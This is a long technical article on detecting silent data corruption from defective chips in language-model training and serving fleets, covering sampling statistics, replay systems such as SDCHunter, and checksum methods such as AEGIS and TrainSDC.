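Suppose 1,000 replicas share the requests equally, and a defect in one of them spoils 10% of its answers. Across the whole fleet, the share of spoiled answers is

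1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000.

If a share p of answers is bad, the chance that a random sample of n answers contains at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p.

| Share of the bad replica's answers that are spoiled | Answers needed from the whole fleet | Answers needed from that replica |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 300,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000,000 | 3,000 |

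Testing each replica separately also takes 30,000 answers, because the operator doesn't know in advance which of the 1,000 replicas is bad and has to send 30 prompts to each. But it lets the operator trace bad answers to one machine. Three bad answers would look like ordinary mistakes among 30,000 unlabelled ones, but they are suspicious when they all come from the same replica's 30.

The table also assumes that the tester recognises a spoiled answer, which is harder when healthy models make mistakes too. Suppose the healthy model gets 80% of a benchmark's questions right. The bad replica spoils a tenth of its correct answers and scores 72%, but the fleet's average only falls from 80% to 79.992%. If the answers are independent, the standard error of a score based on n of them is

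√(0.8 × 0.2 / n).

The operator would need about 100 million answers from across the fleet for the drop in the average score to be twice the standard error. If the operator scored the bad replica separately, 100 answers would be enough. Repeating a benchmark across the fleet and averaging the results is therefore a very weak test for a rare failure, because halving the standard error takes four times as many answers.

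Even 100 answers per replica would produce false alarms. About 2% of healthy replicas, or roughly 20 in a fleet of 1,000, would score at least two standard errors too low by chance. The operator can retest those and flag only the ones that fail again.

The same arithmetic helps explain why Anthropic's routing error was hard to notice in August. If misrouted answers had scored ten percentage points lower than the rest (an invented figure), a benchmark run on live traffic would have fallen by 0.08 points when 0.8% of requests were affected, and by 1.6 points in the worst hour.

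### Random choices and small shifts

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, which hides small changes further. Suppose a fault raises the probability of a wrong word at some point in an answer from 2% to 3%. A tester who saw only the chosen words would need to repeat the prompt about 800 times for the expected difference to be twice the standard error.

Always choosing the most probable token removes sampling randomness but not the rounding differences between healthy machines. In *When the Hardware Lies*, Pan cites a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times this way on healthy hardware, produced 80 different answers. Pan concludes that exact comparison no longer works for language models because it constantly raises false alarms. This is true of most services today, but exact comparison would work again if operators made their test runs bitwise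 deterministic.

An operator can also compare the model's probabilities instead of the words it outputs. A shift from 2% to 3% is then visible in a single run if rounding differences are smaller.

### Test prompts for every replica

To check for changes, an operator could first run a fixed set of prompts through the evaluated model on hardware known to be healthy, and save the resulting tokens and probabilities. The operator would then regularly send the same prompts to every replica and compare the results. The prompts should include some that the model ought to refuse, since a safety failure might not affect the model's scores in mathematics or coding.

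Comparing replicas with each other finds one that differs from the rest. It can't find a change that affects all of them, such as a badly converted weight file, so the operator also needs to compare them with the saved results from the evaluation. Comparing replicas works best when they run on the same kind of chip, because rounding can differ between chips.

OpenAI used a coarser version of this check while investigating complaints about Codex, its programming tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that engineers ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found slightly worse performance on some older machines. A separate analysis of how often users came back gave this finding some support, and OpenAI removed the machines. Tibo doesn't say why those machines performed worse, so the cause may not have been corruption.

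If a fixed set of prompts never produces the numbers on which a defective chip fails, the replica passes every time. Adding new prompts helps, as long as the operator also runs them on a trusted replica to get the correct results. The tests should also run on busy servers, because Zhipu's fault appeared only under load.

The 10% error rate in the example is also far higher than a typical defective chip would cause. Google's median defective accelerator produced one wrong output per 1,100 hours. At that rate, an operator would have to test one replica for about 3,300 hours, or four and a half months, to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. Test prompts can find a badly broken replica or a wrong configuration, but to find rarer faults, operators need diagnostics that stress the chip itself.

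### Watching the model's internal values

Another approach is to monitor the calculations behind real users' answers, which Meta does with a method it calls divergence detection. For each neuron (a unit in the network that outputs one number), Meta records the range and frequency of the values it normally produces on a particular kind of work. If the values later depart from this pattern, the hardware may be corrupting them. The method is resource-intensive, so Meta suggests applying it to a sample of requests.

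Divergence detection doesn't need a correct answer for comparison, and it should work well for enormous values or a neuron that is suddenly always zero. An occasional wrong value within the normal range would be much harder to detect. Checking only a sample of requests further reduces the chance of detection. If a fault spoiled one answer in 10,000 and Meta checked 1% of requests, it would check about one spoiled answer for every million requests served. Meta hasn't published how many faults the method finds or how often it raises a false alarm.

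Zhipu found another signal in speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by having a faster method draft several tokens at a time. The large model checks the draft and accepts the tokens consistent with its own predictions. Very few drafted tokens were accepted when the output was garbled, and unusually many when the model was repeating itself. Zhipu's servers now stop an answer when the acceptance rate falls outside set limits. This check covers every answer and adds almost no computation, but a fluent answer with one wrong fact would probably pass.

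### What user complaints can reveal

User reports were decisive in both of Anthropic's cases. On its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), the company credited detailed reports from users with helping it isolate the bugs. Complaints can reveal even a rare fault when a service keeps sending the same person to the same server. In the example, someone whose requests all go to the bad replica would see 10% of answers spoiled, even though the rate across the fleet is one in 10,000.

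User complaints are also noisy. Willison notes that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded, and OpenAI's Codex investigation found several small problems but no single large one. OpenAI changed its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it, and the engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. With that information, an operator can check whether one machine attracts more complaints than expected for its share of the traffic.

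Complaints are a poor way to detect failed refusals. People report answers that are useless to them, but someone who asks for dangerous instructions and gets them has no reason to complain. An operator would have to look for these failures by running test prompts or checking real conversations.

Outsiders are in a weaker position because they usually can't choose which replica answers them. To find the bad replica in the example, they would need to sample the whole fleet. They also can't rely on the operator's own test results if they suspect the operator of substituting another model.

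## How do operators find the defective devices?

Operators test chips before and during service, but these tests miss many defective devices because a fault may appear only when the chip processes particular numbers or after months of use. Operators can find more of them by rerunning the same training work on different machines and comparing the results, but they usually do this only after a job has visibly gone wrong.

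### Testing before and during service

A new machine first goes through burn-in, a period of heavy testing before it joins the fleet. In one example from Mitra and colleagues, a few days of testing between installation and first use found 12% of the defective machines. Later tests on the installed fleet found another 29%. Operators presumably found the remaining 59% in other ways, for instance when users noticed wrong results.

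A machine running a thorough test can't do other work, so testing machines in service reduces the cluster's capacity. In 2021 Dixit and colleagues described three approaches, including opportunistic and periodic testing. In opportunistic testing, operators test machines that are already out of use for maintenance. This takes away little capacity but reaches only the machines that happen to need maintenance. In periodic testing, operators take every machine out of service on a schedule, for example every 15 days.

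Meta's Fleetscanner tool runs small targeted programs during firmware upgrades and repairs, and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. A chip that becomes defective between tests would run for three or four weeks on average before its next test, which could miss the fault. A second tool, Ripple, runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside live work and covers the fleet in days. It can find a new fault sooner, but a rare error is unlikely to appear during such a short test.

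Meta's Hardware Sentinel analyses software exceptions (errors that interrupt a program) for patterns that point to a particular processor core, so it doesn't need to run tests. An ordinary software bug should cause exceptions on many machines, so exceptions that recur on only one suggest a defective core. OpenAI's engineers used similar reasoning when they traced a group of database crashes to a single machine. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms its testing-based methods by 41%, but doesn't explain exactly what the percentage measures.

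The method seems much weaker on GPUs. When Zheng and colleagues tried it on defective GPUs at ByteDance, it identified only 17.5% of them. The method depends on wrong values causing a visible failure, and most of the corruption that ByteDance has found in training didn't cause one.

### Turning ordinary programs into tests

Many tests compare a program's result with a known answer, so they only work with programs whose answers engineers already know. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for testing CPUs without known answers. The tool takes an ordinary program and adds a second copy of each instruction that it can safely repeat. The processor runs both copies on the same inputs, and the program reports an error if the outputs differ.

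This works because a defective chip often gives different results for the same instruction. In 24% of the cases the tool caught on 14 defective servers, both copies were wrong, but in different ways. The check misses an error that is identical both times.

The team ran its modified programs on more than 3,000 servers that Google had set aside as suspect or defective. In modified versions of a Google test suite, the added checks found 89 defective servers, 39% more than the 64 that the suite's original checks found. Added checks in programs that imitate ordinary data-centre work found another 11. Without the added checks, those programs couldn't have served as tests because they have no built-in answer to check.

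The total of 100 doesn't give the tool's recall (the share of defective devices it finds), because nobody knows how many of the 3,000 servers were defective. The researchers also had 20 servers that had failed an earlier test by Google or the CPU vendor. Neither the tool nor the original suite found anything wrong with six of them.

Tests that used short instruction sequences did much worse. Vavelidou and colleagues took the individual instructions that had failed on the other 14 servers and repeated them for 100 hours, using both the original inputs and new ones. Only one server failed again. Adding the few instructions around each failure exposed one more. What the processor ran before an instruction mattered more than how often it ran that instruction, which is a reason to test with long and varied programs.

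The added arithmetic checks made programs about 2.2 times slower on average, or 1.6 times slower when the programs compared results only at every eighth instruction. That slowdown is acceptable on a machine under test but hard to accept on one serving users.

### Why estimates for vendor tests disagree

GPU makers supply diagnostic programs, and three ByteDance teams have published very different estimates of how well these work. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, report 70% recall for Nvidia's Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD). Zheng and colleagues found that EUD caught only 30% of their confirmed defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostics on eight machines that had corrupted data and caught two.

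The lowest figure is unlikely to be due to chance, because a test with 70% recall would catch two or fewer of eight defective machines only about 1% of the time. Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier screening, since all eight machines had already passed ByteDance's stress tests.

Suppose a delivery contains 100 defective GPUs and a test catches 70 of them, a recall of 70%. The other 30 enter service. If the operator later repeats the test on those 30 and it catches eight, the test's recall for that group is 27%. The 70% figure is relevant to somebody checking new hardware, and the 27% figure to somebody investigating a GPU that has already passed.

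Screening probably isn't the whole explanation, because it can remove only GPUs that are already defective, and most of the faults in ByteDance's records appeared after deployment. If those GPUs were healthy when they passed screening, a later test should catch the usual share of them, unless faults that develop in service are harder to trigger. Wan and colleagues don't describe the devices behind their 70%. All three estimates are probably too high, because they leave out defective GPUs that no method has found.

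Vendor tests are also slow. Lei and colleagues say a typical run takes several hours per GPU, and Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines behind one case of corruption. In another case, EUD removed a clock-speed setting that engineers had applied, and training ran slower until they found the cause.

### Making two runs comparable

A test that resembles real training is more likely to trigger the faults that affect it. In one ByteDance test, every machine loads the same fixed weights into a small model built like the one in training, runs one training step on the same input, and compares its output bit by bit with the other machines' outputs. Meta runs a few training steps on a model known to train well and looks for undefined values or diverging gradients. Either test can still miss a fault triggered only by numbers outside its fixed input.

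Replaying the actual job avoids this problem. Engineers restore a checkpoint, rerun the faulty steps on different machines and compare the results. This works only if healthy machines produce identical results, so training must be deterministic. Training can still use random choices, such as the order of the examples, but the software has to make the same choices in every run.

Zheng and colleagues describe what this required at ByteDance. GPU libraries often time several versions of a kernel and use the fastest, and different versions may add numbers in different orders. The engineers turned off this selection. They also fixed the order in which many parts of a GPU add to the same memory location, and rewrote kernels that send tokens to experts.

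Communication between machines needs similar treatment. The library that sums gradients normally chooses its method based on the state of the network, for example passing partial sums around a ring or combining them in a tree. A failed network card can therefore change the order of the additions and alter the result on healthy GPUs. ByteDance keeps the method, the number of parallel channels and the order of the messages constant, even during normal training, so that a replay matches the run that failed.

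Step times reportedly changed by less than 0.01%, while debugging time fell by 70%. But *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from another group including ByteDance engineers, calls determinism across the full software stack "too costly, if not infeasible". The disagreement may be mostly about what to count as overhead. Step time excludes the work of rewriting kernels and keeping them deterministic as the training code changes. It may also exclude delays when the network deteriorates and the library can't adapt.

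Zhou and colleagues control the avoidable sources of variation and treat any remaining difference as a possible fault. Their tool compares two runs and finds the first operation whose results differ. It has helped diagnose 20 production bugs and, in a separate mode, found more than 21 cases of SDC. Experts had spent five days looking for one of the software bugs, which turned out to be a timing error in a single kernel. A mismatch shows engineers where to look, but they still have to determine whether hardware or software caused it.

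### How SDCHunter finds one GPU

ByteDance's SDCHunter is an automated replay system. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so each complete copy occupies a group of GPUs, which divide its layers into consecutive pipeline stages. Each stage passes its results to the next. After an alert, such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash, SDCHunter takes these steps:

1. It loads a recent checkpoint and divides the copies of the model into two halves.
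2. It gives both halves the same batch of training data, so that every calculation happens twice on different hardware.
3. It hashes the values passing between pipeline stages and compares the hashes from matching points in the two halves. On healthy hardware, they are identical.
4. It removes the machines in the group that disagrees, and training resumes on the others from the latest verified checkpoint.
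5. Separately from the main job, it replays the faulty step on the suspect group and a healthy one, now comparing hashes layer by layer. The first tensor (a block of numbers) that differs points to the faulty operation and the GPU that performed it.
6. It runs hardware diagnostics on that GPU. If the GPU passes, SDCHunter replays the recorded work many times to reproduce the error.

A difference between two halves doesn't show which one is wrong. If there is no majority, SDCHunter runs a third copy on spare machines and compares all three. The method assumes that at least one copy is healthy. Defective GPUs are rare and fail in different ways, so they are unlikely to produce the same wrong hash in every copy. But if the checkpoint contains damaged weights, both halves start with the same damage, so it doesn't make them differ. SDCHunter can still find the defective GPU, but not the damage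 it did to the weights earlier.

Comparing in two phases saves time. In one test, hashing only the values that GPUs exchange slowed training by 4.3%, hashing every layer by 36.6%, and hashing after every kernel by 684%. The complete system's overhead stayed below 4% in trials on 128 and 512 GPUs. The first phase replays fewer than 100 steps, and training resumes within an hour. Finding the individual GPU takes up to another hour but doesn't delay the job.

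Zheng and colleagues compared SDCHunter with several alternatives on defective GPUs and on faults they injected. The alternatives included GPU-Burn, a stress test that repeats matrix multiplications, and PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors.

| Method | Real defective GPUs found | Injected faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware Sentinel | 17.5% | Not reported |
| GPU-Burn | 20% | Not reported |
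| Monitoring the loss or gradient norm | 25% | 16–17% |
| Nvidia's EUD | 30% | Not reported |
| PEPPA-X | 37.5% | Not reported |
| Checking the optimiser's values against limits | 50% | 33% |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% |

SDCHunter may have been tested on real GPUs it had already identified as defective, in which case it was certain to score 100%. It had identified 40 defective GPUs in service, and every percentage for real GPUs corresponds to a whole number out of 40. The 91% for injected faults is better evidence, although injected faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones. SDCHunter detected the injected faults after three steps on average, compared with more than 100 for monitoring the loss or gradient norm.

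Rare errors remain hard to detect. A fault that recurs in one step out of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 100 steps. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless report finding GPUs with much rarer errors, perhaps because each step repeats similar operations many times. SDCHunter also starts only after an alert, so corruption without visible symptoms wouldn't trigger it. Detecting such corruption requires checks built into the computation itself.

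### Halving the cluster and saving more often

Meta searches for a defective machine by splitting the cluster in half and running short training jobs on the parts. If undefined values appear in one half, engineers split that half and test again. Narrowing 2,048 machines to one takes 11 rounds. Engineers then replace that machine and resume the main job from a checkpoint.

This search depends on the fault reappearing in every round. If each short run reproduces it with a probability of 90%, the chance of seeing it in all 11 rounds is about 31%, so engineers would often have to repeat a round. Changing the size of the cluster can also change the calculations. Meta notes that the method is less dependable for gradients that are wrong but still ordinary numbers.

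Wan and colleagues use two rounds instead. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The first round divides them into six groups of consecutive numbers, and the fault appears in the group containing 12, 13, 14 and 15. The second round regroups them by their remainder after division by six, and the fault appears in the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups. This assumes that only one machine is faulty and that the fault appears in both rounds. ByteDance needed the method for only 1.23% of failures in 19 large training jobs.

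Frequent checkpoints limit how much work a fault destroys. When Meta is looking for the source of undefined values, it saves checkpoints at increasingly short intervals, which also helps engineers narrow down when the trouble began. Saving a large model used to be too slow to do often. ByteDance now copies the training state into ordinary memory and onto other machines while the GPUs keep working, and can save after every step with less than 0.9% overhead.

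Saving more checkpoints doesn't help engineers tell which ones are sound, because a machine saves slightly wrong weights the same way it saves correct ones. If training is deterministic, engineers could start from a trusted checkpoint, repeat the following steps on healthy machines and check whether the result matches the next saved checkpoint. This would locate the damage, but they would have to repeat the work.

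### What carries over to serving

The device tests are the easiest method to carry over to serving fleets, because an operator can withdraw one replica for testing while the others continue to answer users. Replay should need only the suspect replica and a healthy one with the same weights, rather than half a cluster as in training. Serving doesn't change the weights, so engineers don't have to search for the step at which the damage began.

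Knowing when to start a replay is harder. A serving replica has no loss curve to reveal a fault, and Meta says that tracing corruption through a serving cluster requires resource-intensive measurements at each stage. To repeat a suspicious answer exactly, the operator needs the user's request, the random choices and often the other requests that the server handled at the same time. Keeping that information may conflict with privacy rules like those that slowed Anthropic's investigation. ByteDance's figure of less than 0.01% for the overhead of determinism also comes from training, where batches are much more regular than users' requests.

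Device tests can't detect model substitution, because it needs no defective hardware. For accidental faults, records from individual GPUs could give operators an earlier warning than complaints do. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a prototype that records which GPU made an error, where in the calculation it occurred and how large it was. Fleet-management software could then compare each GPU's error rate with the average and withdraw any GPU that was getting worse. The prototype works only for integer arithmetic, so it would suit models quantised to integers but not those running in bfloat16.

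## Can a computation be checked while it runs?

Software can check most of a model's arithmetic while it runs. ByteDance's checks slow training by about 1–3%, and a research system that runs every training operation twice adds 3–14% overhead. Serving has less redundant computation to use for checks, and the evidence there comes from injected faults.

Unlike SDCHunter, these checks don't wait for an alert. They compare each result with something it should equal.

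### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third. Each number in the product comes from one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the top right number in the product is 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22. The whole product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

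*Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) traces the standard check to a 1984 paper by Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham. The check calculates the sum of each row of the matrix product AB in two ways. The first adds up the finished rows, which gives 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93. The second, which doesn't use the finished product, adds up the rows of B to get 11 and 15, then multiplies A by these sums to get 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

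If a fault changes the 22 to 30, the first row adds up to 49 instead of 41, so the error is in that row. To find the column, the software adds up the columns of A, which gives 4 and 6, and multiplies these sums by B, which gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. The columns of the corrupted product add up to 62 and 80, so the error is in the second column and is 8 too large. The software can therefore subtract 8 from the number in the first row and second column to restore the 22, without repeating the multiplication.

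The check takes little computation because it replaces a matrix with a single column of sums. Multiplying two n by n matrices in the ordinary way takes n<sup>3</sup> multiplications, while the row check takes n<sup>2</sup> and some additions. For n = 4,096, that is about 69 billion multiplications compared with 17 million. The difference in running time is smaller, because the GPU may have to read the numbers from memory again, which can take longer than the arithmetic.

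Row and column checks can miss errors that cancel out. If one fault changed 19 to 27 and another changed 22 to 14, the first row would still add up to 41. The column check would catch this pair, but four errors can cancel across both rows and columns, so that neither check detects them.

A method named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds closes this gap by choosing 0 or 1 at random for each column and adding up only the columns that got a 1, instead of every column. In the example with the 30, the product fails the check whenever the second column is included, which happens half the time. Any wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. To see why, take a row that contains an error and fix the random choices for all columns except one that has an error in that row. At most one of the two choices for that column can make the row's errors cancel.

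Repeating the check with k independent sets of random choices reduces the probability to at most 1/2<sup>k</sup>, which is below one in a million for k = 20. This limit holds even if somebody chose the errors deliberately, as long as they didn't know the random choices beforehand. Accidental errors are unlikely to cancel exactly, so systems that look for hardware faults generally use plain sums.

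### Why rounding hides faults

With whole numbers, the two sums are exactly equal. With rounded fractions, they differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the software has to ignore differences below some threshold. Suppose one row of a product has 4,096 numbers, all between 32 and 64. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers in this range are 0.25 apart, so rounding changes each number by up to 0.125. If these changes are random, they typically add up to about 4.6 over the whole row (0.25 / √12 × √4,096). A fault that turned a 50 into a 46 would change the sum by only 4, so the check could not distinguish it from rounding error.

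The traditional way to set the threshold doesn't work in low-precision formats. It uses K × u, where K is the number of products the chip adds for each output and u is the relative gap between neighbouring numbers in the format. The mathematics behind this method requires K × u to be at most 0.01. For K = 4,096, Khosla gives values of about 0.0005 in the 32-bit format, 4 in 16-bit floating point and 32 in bfloat16.

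Ma and colleagues got false alarms on healthy machines when they tried checksums in bfloat16, so they ran their test in 32-bit arithmetic. Khosla reports that the checksums in that test missed the corruption on 14 of the 15 faulty machines. Ma and colleagues attribute this to errors that were small compared with the matrices and looked like rounding. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the faults were outside the matrix multiplication circuits. The change of format could also have mattered, since 32-bit arithmetic can use different circuits from bfloat16 and may not trigger the same fault.

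To set a threshold for bfloat16, Khosla ran 20,000 multiplications on a healthy GPU, recorded how much the two sums differed, and extrapolated to a value that the difference should exceed in about one in a million healthy multiplications. He then flipped single bits in the results.

| Bit flipped | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| One of the four higher exponent bits | 166 of 200 |
| One of the four lower exponent bits | 138 of 200 |
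| Sign bit | 156 of 200 |
| One of the four higher fraction bits | 10 of 200 |
| One of the three lowest fraction bits | 0 of 200 |

The check caught 76% of the exponent flips, below the 90% target Khosla set before collecting data. It missed all 600 faults in the lowest fraction bits, even though each flipped two or four bits at once. The experiment used one older type of GPU and random matrices, so its threshold may not suit other hardware.

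Khosla also found a bug in his analysis code that lowered the apparent detection rate by up to 14 percentage points. Some exponent flips made the difference between the sums infinite or undefined. The code's comparison with the threshold then came out false, so it counted some of the most extreme errors as undetected.

Even one false alarm per million multiplications is a lot in a large job. If 10,000 GPUs each performed 1,000 multiplications in a training step, each step would produce about ten false alarms. A practical system needs a more sensitive checksum and a way to confirm its alarms.

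### How AEGIS checks a training run

AEGIS, which found 18 incidents in ByteDance's training jobs, avoids much of the rounding by computing its checksums from the sum of a GPU's running totals before they are rounded to bfloat16. The GPU's matrix circuits multiply bfloat16 numbers but keep these totals in 32-bit accumulators, and round them only when storing them.

To measure the benefit, Lei and colleagues injected errors of different sizes. They expressed each size as a multiple of the median difference between the two sums, measured with 32-bit totals and no injected faults.

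| Relative size of the error | Detected from bfloat16 results | Detected from 32-bit accumulators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 19% | 100% |
| 100 | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

Checksums computed from bfloat16 results detected errors as reliably only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. ByteDance tried bfloat16 checksums in production but never located a fault with them.

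For attention, AEGIS uses a different identity, based on the fact that the attention shares behind each token's output add up to 1. Call the matrix of these shares P, the gradient for the outputs dO and the gradient for the values dV. The backward pass calculates

dV = P<sup>T</sup> dO,

where P<sup>T</sup> is P with its rows and columns swapped. This divides each output's gradient among the values according to the shares. Because the shares add up to 1, the columns of dV must have the same sums as the columns of dO.

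In an example with two tokens, the first token's output comes entirely from its own value, while the second's comes 25% from the first value and 75% from its own. If the gradients for the two outputs are 4 and 8, the gradients for the values are 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 6 and 0.75 × 8 = 6. Both pairs of gradients add up to 12. If a fault changes the 75% to 50%, the second value's gradient becomes 4, and the value gradients' total falls to 10.

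This comparison covers several calculations. To save memory, the usual attention program recomputes the shares in the backward pass, using a normalising total saved in the forward pass. An error in the total or in the recomputed shares can stop the shares from adding up to 1. But the comparison can't detect a query or key that was already wrong when it reached attention, because attention turns any scores into shares that add up to 1. Detecting those errors requires checking the multiplications that produce the queries and keys.

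AEGIS also checks calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, a training program often discards the intermediate results of the forward pass and computes them again when the backward pass needs them, which is called activation recomputation. If the calculation is bitwise deterministic, the two sets of results should be identical. AEGIS reduces each set to a short fingerprint using exclusive-or, which records for each bit position whether an odd number of values have a 1 there. If the fingerprints differ, one of the calculations went wrong. AEGIS needs to fingerprint only the last result in a chain of operations, since an error earlier in the chain normally changes that result too.

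A suspicious checksum, unlike a fingerprint mismatch, could be due to rounding, so AEGIS repeats part of the calculation before reporting a fault. For a typical multiplication, it saves the input row with the largest discrepancy and the matching output row, then recomputes the output row and compares it bit by bit with the saved copy. It does most of this while the GPU would otherwise wait for another pipeline stage, and reserves a short period at the end of each step for the rest. To limit repeats, AEGIS raises its threshold after a suspicious result, then gradually lowers it if no more appear.

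Fingerprints found 12 of the 18 incidents, and checksums and related warnings found the other six. Fingerprints covered more types of operation, and ByteDance ran the checksums on only a sample, so the higher count doesn't mean fingerprints are more sensitive. In a separate test, Lei and colleagues ran training ten times on each of eight machines that had previously corrupted data. AEGIS caught all eight, but none of its methods did so alone.

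AEGIS slowed training by an average of 2.35% and at most 2.6% with every check running, in tests with up to 1,024 GPUs. The average slowdown was 1.61% for a version that did not fully check the multiplications that produce weight gradients. Sampling reduced the slowdown to 0.86% in production. A sampled check should eventually catch a recurring fault, but the fault may have affected many updates by then.

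AEGIS doesn't check some simple operations that treat each number separately, or calculations outside the model's main layers. It can also miss an error that recurs identically when a calculation is repeated, because activation recomputation runs on the same GPU as the original calculation, and the repeat that follows a suspicious checksum apparently does too. Device tests with known answers are better at finding such faults, because every run of the right test exposes them.

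### Running the work twice

Tung and colleagues write that detecting errors by repetition conventionally requires twice the computation, and that correcting them requires three times as much, because a third result is needed to form a majority.

*SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces this overhead for training. Like AEGIS, it uses activation recomputation as a second run of the forward pass. It runs most of the remaining repeats, including those of the backward pass, while a GPU's arithmetic circuits are idle because the GPU is exchanging data with other GPUs or waiting for them. Deferring a repeat means keeping its inputs in memory, so if memory runs short, SpareTrain repeats the quickest operations immediately.

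In tests on up to 32 GPUs, SpareTrain was 3–14% slower than unprotected training and 12–35% faster than plain duplication. These figures imply that plain duplication ran at well over half the unprotected speed, probably because it repeats the calculations but not the communication. SpareTrain covers operations that have no known convenient checksum. Like AEGIS, it has difficulty detecting errors that repeat identically on one GPU, although Park and colleagues describe its error detection as complete.

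Repeating the work on a different machine solves that problem. Meta describes shadow nodes, which repeat randomly chosen training steps from the same checkpoint as the main machines. If the results differ, training halts. It then resumes on the rest of the cluster with replacement machines, while engineers investigate only the machines whose results differed. The method needs several pools of spare machines, more data traffic and major changes to the training program. Meta gives no figures for its overhead or for how many faults it has found.

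Random checks are poor at catching rare faults. Google's median defective accelerator would corrupt about one ten-second step in 400,000. Shadow nodes that repeated a random 1% of steps would take 40 million steps on average, or nearly 13 years, to catch it. Random checks are much better suited to a machine that makes errors every few minutes.

### Protecting the sensitive parts and redoing bad steps

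Repeating only the calculations whose errors are hard to notice later takes less computation. Faults in attention's queries and keys did lasting damage with little immediate effect on the loss, so Xia and colleagues designed TrainSDC to compute queries and keys twice and compare fingerprints of the results. The first fingerprint is a plain exclusive-or, in which changes to the same bit in two values cancel, so TrainSDC adds a second that depends on each value's position.

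For the rest of the forward pass, TrainSDC measures how much selected layers change the typical size of the values passing through them. It compares each GPU with the median of the others and raises an alarm if one stands out. After an alarm, the program discards the gradients and repeats the step before updating the weights.

TrainSDC protects the backward pass by making errors less harmful rather than detecting them. It multiplies the loss by 2<sup>15</sup>, which scales every gradient by the same factor, and divides the gradients by 2<sup>15</sup> before the update. For example, a gradient of 2<sup>−25</sup> has the exponent bits 01100110 in bfloat16, and flipping exponent bit 4 from 0 to 1 would make it 65,536 times too large. After scaling, the exponent bits are 01110101, so flipping bit 4 divides the gradient by 65,536 instead. The training step then loses one small contribution, which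 usually matters much less than adding a huge false one. Flips in some other bits, including the top one, remain dangerous.

TrainSDC slowed training by 1.65% on a model with about a billion weights and by 6.76% on one with 0.6 billion. The final loss for both models stayed within 0.001 of a fault-free run, even with 100,000 values corrupted at a time, which made unprotected training diverge. But TrainSDC detected only 71% of the forward-pass faults in the larger model and 63% in the smaller one. It caught every fault injected directly into the protected queries and keys. Many of the faults it missed were in the attention scores and shares calculated from them. Since the final loss barely changed, the missed faults probably did little harm in these runs.

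These tests also assumed that faults were temporary, and the repeated steps ran without injected faults. ByteDance's confirmed faults were all permanent, though intermittent, so on real hardware a repeated step could go wrong too. The program would then need to move the work to another GPU.

Altenbernd and colleagues repeat a training step when the resulting update looks wrong, without checking individual calculations. Their program tracks the typical size of the weight changes in each part of the model and repeats the step if the largest of these jumps compared with the changes seen during warm-up. The test becomes more sensitive if the gradient norm jumps at the same time, and an infinite or undefined norm always triggers a repeat. Monitoring slowed training by about 1%, and the repeats removed the extra loss from injected faults.

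When Xia and colleagues tried this method, it added 11–12% overhead and removed only about 40% of the extra loss caused by small faults. The overhead may have been higher because each GPU in their set-up did less work per step, so the fixed overhead per step was a larger share of the total. The rest of the extra loss remained because the method looks for unusually large updates and can miss corruption that leaves an update at a normal size.

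### What works when a model is serving users

A serving replica runs only the forward pass, so it has no activation recomputation that could double as a check and no gradients to compare. It also produces text one token at a time, so the GPU spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Huang and colleagues point out that checksums add memory traffic to a process already limited by memory, and that engineers would have to rewrite many GPU programs to include them.

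Huang and colleagues therefore propose checksums for selected layers only, and find that this prevents most of the accuracy loss from injected faults with a fraction of the overhead of checking every layer. They estimated the overhead from the number of arithmetic operations, so the actual saving could be quite different if memory traffic is the main constraint.

In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) measured how much checksums slow a model while it serves requests. The slowdown was about 6–13% for models with 3 to 14 billion weights, but smaller when a server handled 64 requests together. These figures exclude the time spent calculating the thresholds, which the researchers measured separately.

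The study also tested a less demanding check, which only detects results that are too large to be possible. A number in a matrix product can't exceed the length of its row multiplied by the length of its column, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the earlier example, the row (1, 2) has length about 2.24 and the column (6, 8) has length 10, so their product can't exceed 22.4. The corrupted value of 30 is above this limit. But to save memory, the study used a single limit for the whole matrix, based on its longest row and column. Here that limit is 5 × 10 = 50, so the check would miss the corrupted 30.

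Even with this loose limit, the check that needs less computation detected 99% as many faults as checksums did in the ordinary layers of four models with seven or eight billion weights. It slowed serving by less than 5%, and by almost nothing on the larger models. Neither method raised a false alarm in fault-free runs, but both missed some errors that changed the answer. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the two methods performed similarly because the checksum thresholds were also loose. Checksums taken from 32-bit accumulators, as in AEGIS, might therefore have a clearer advantage.

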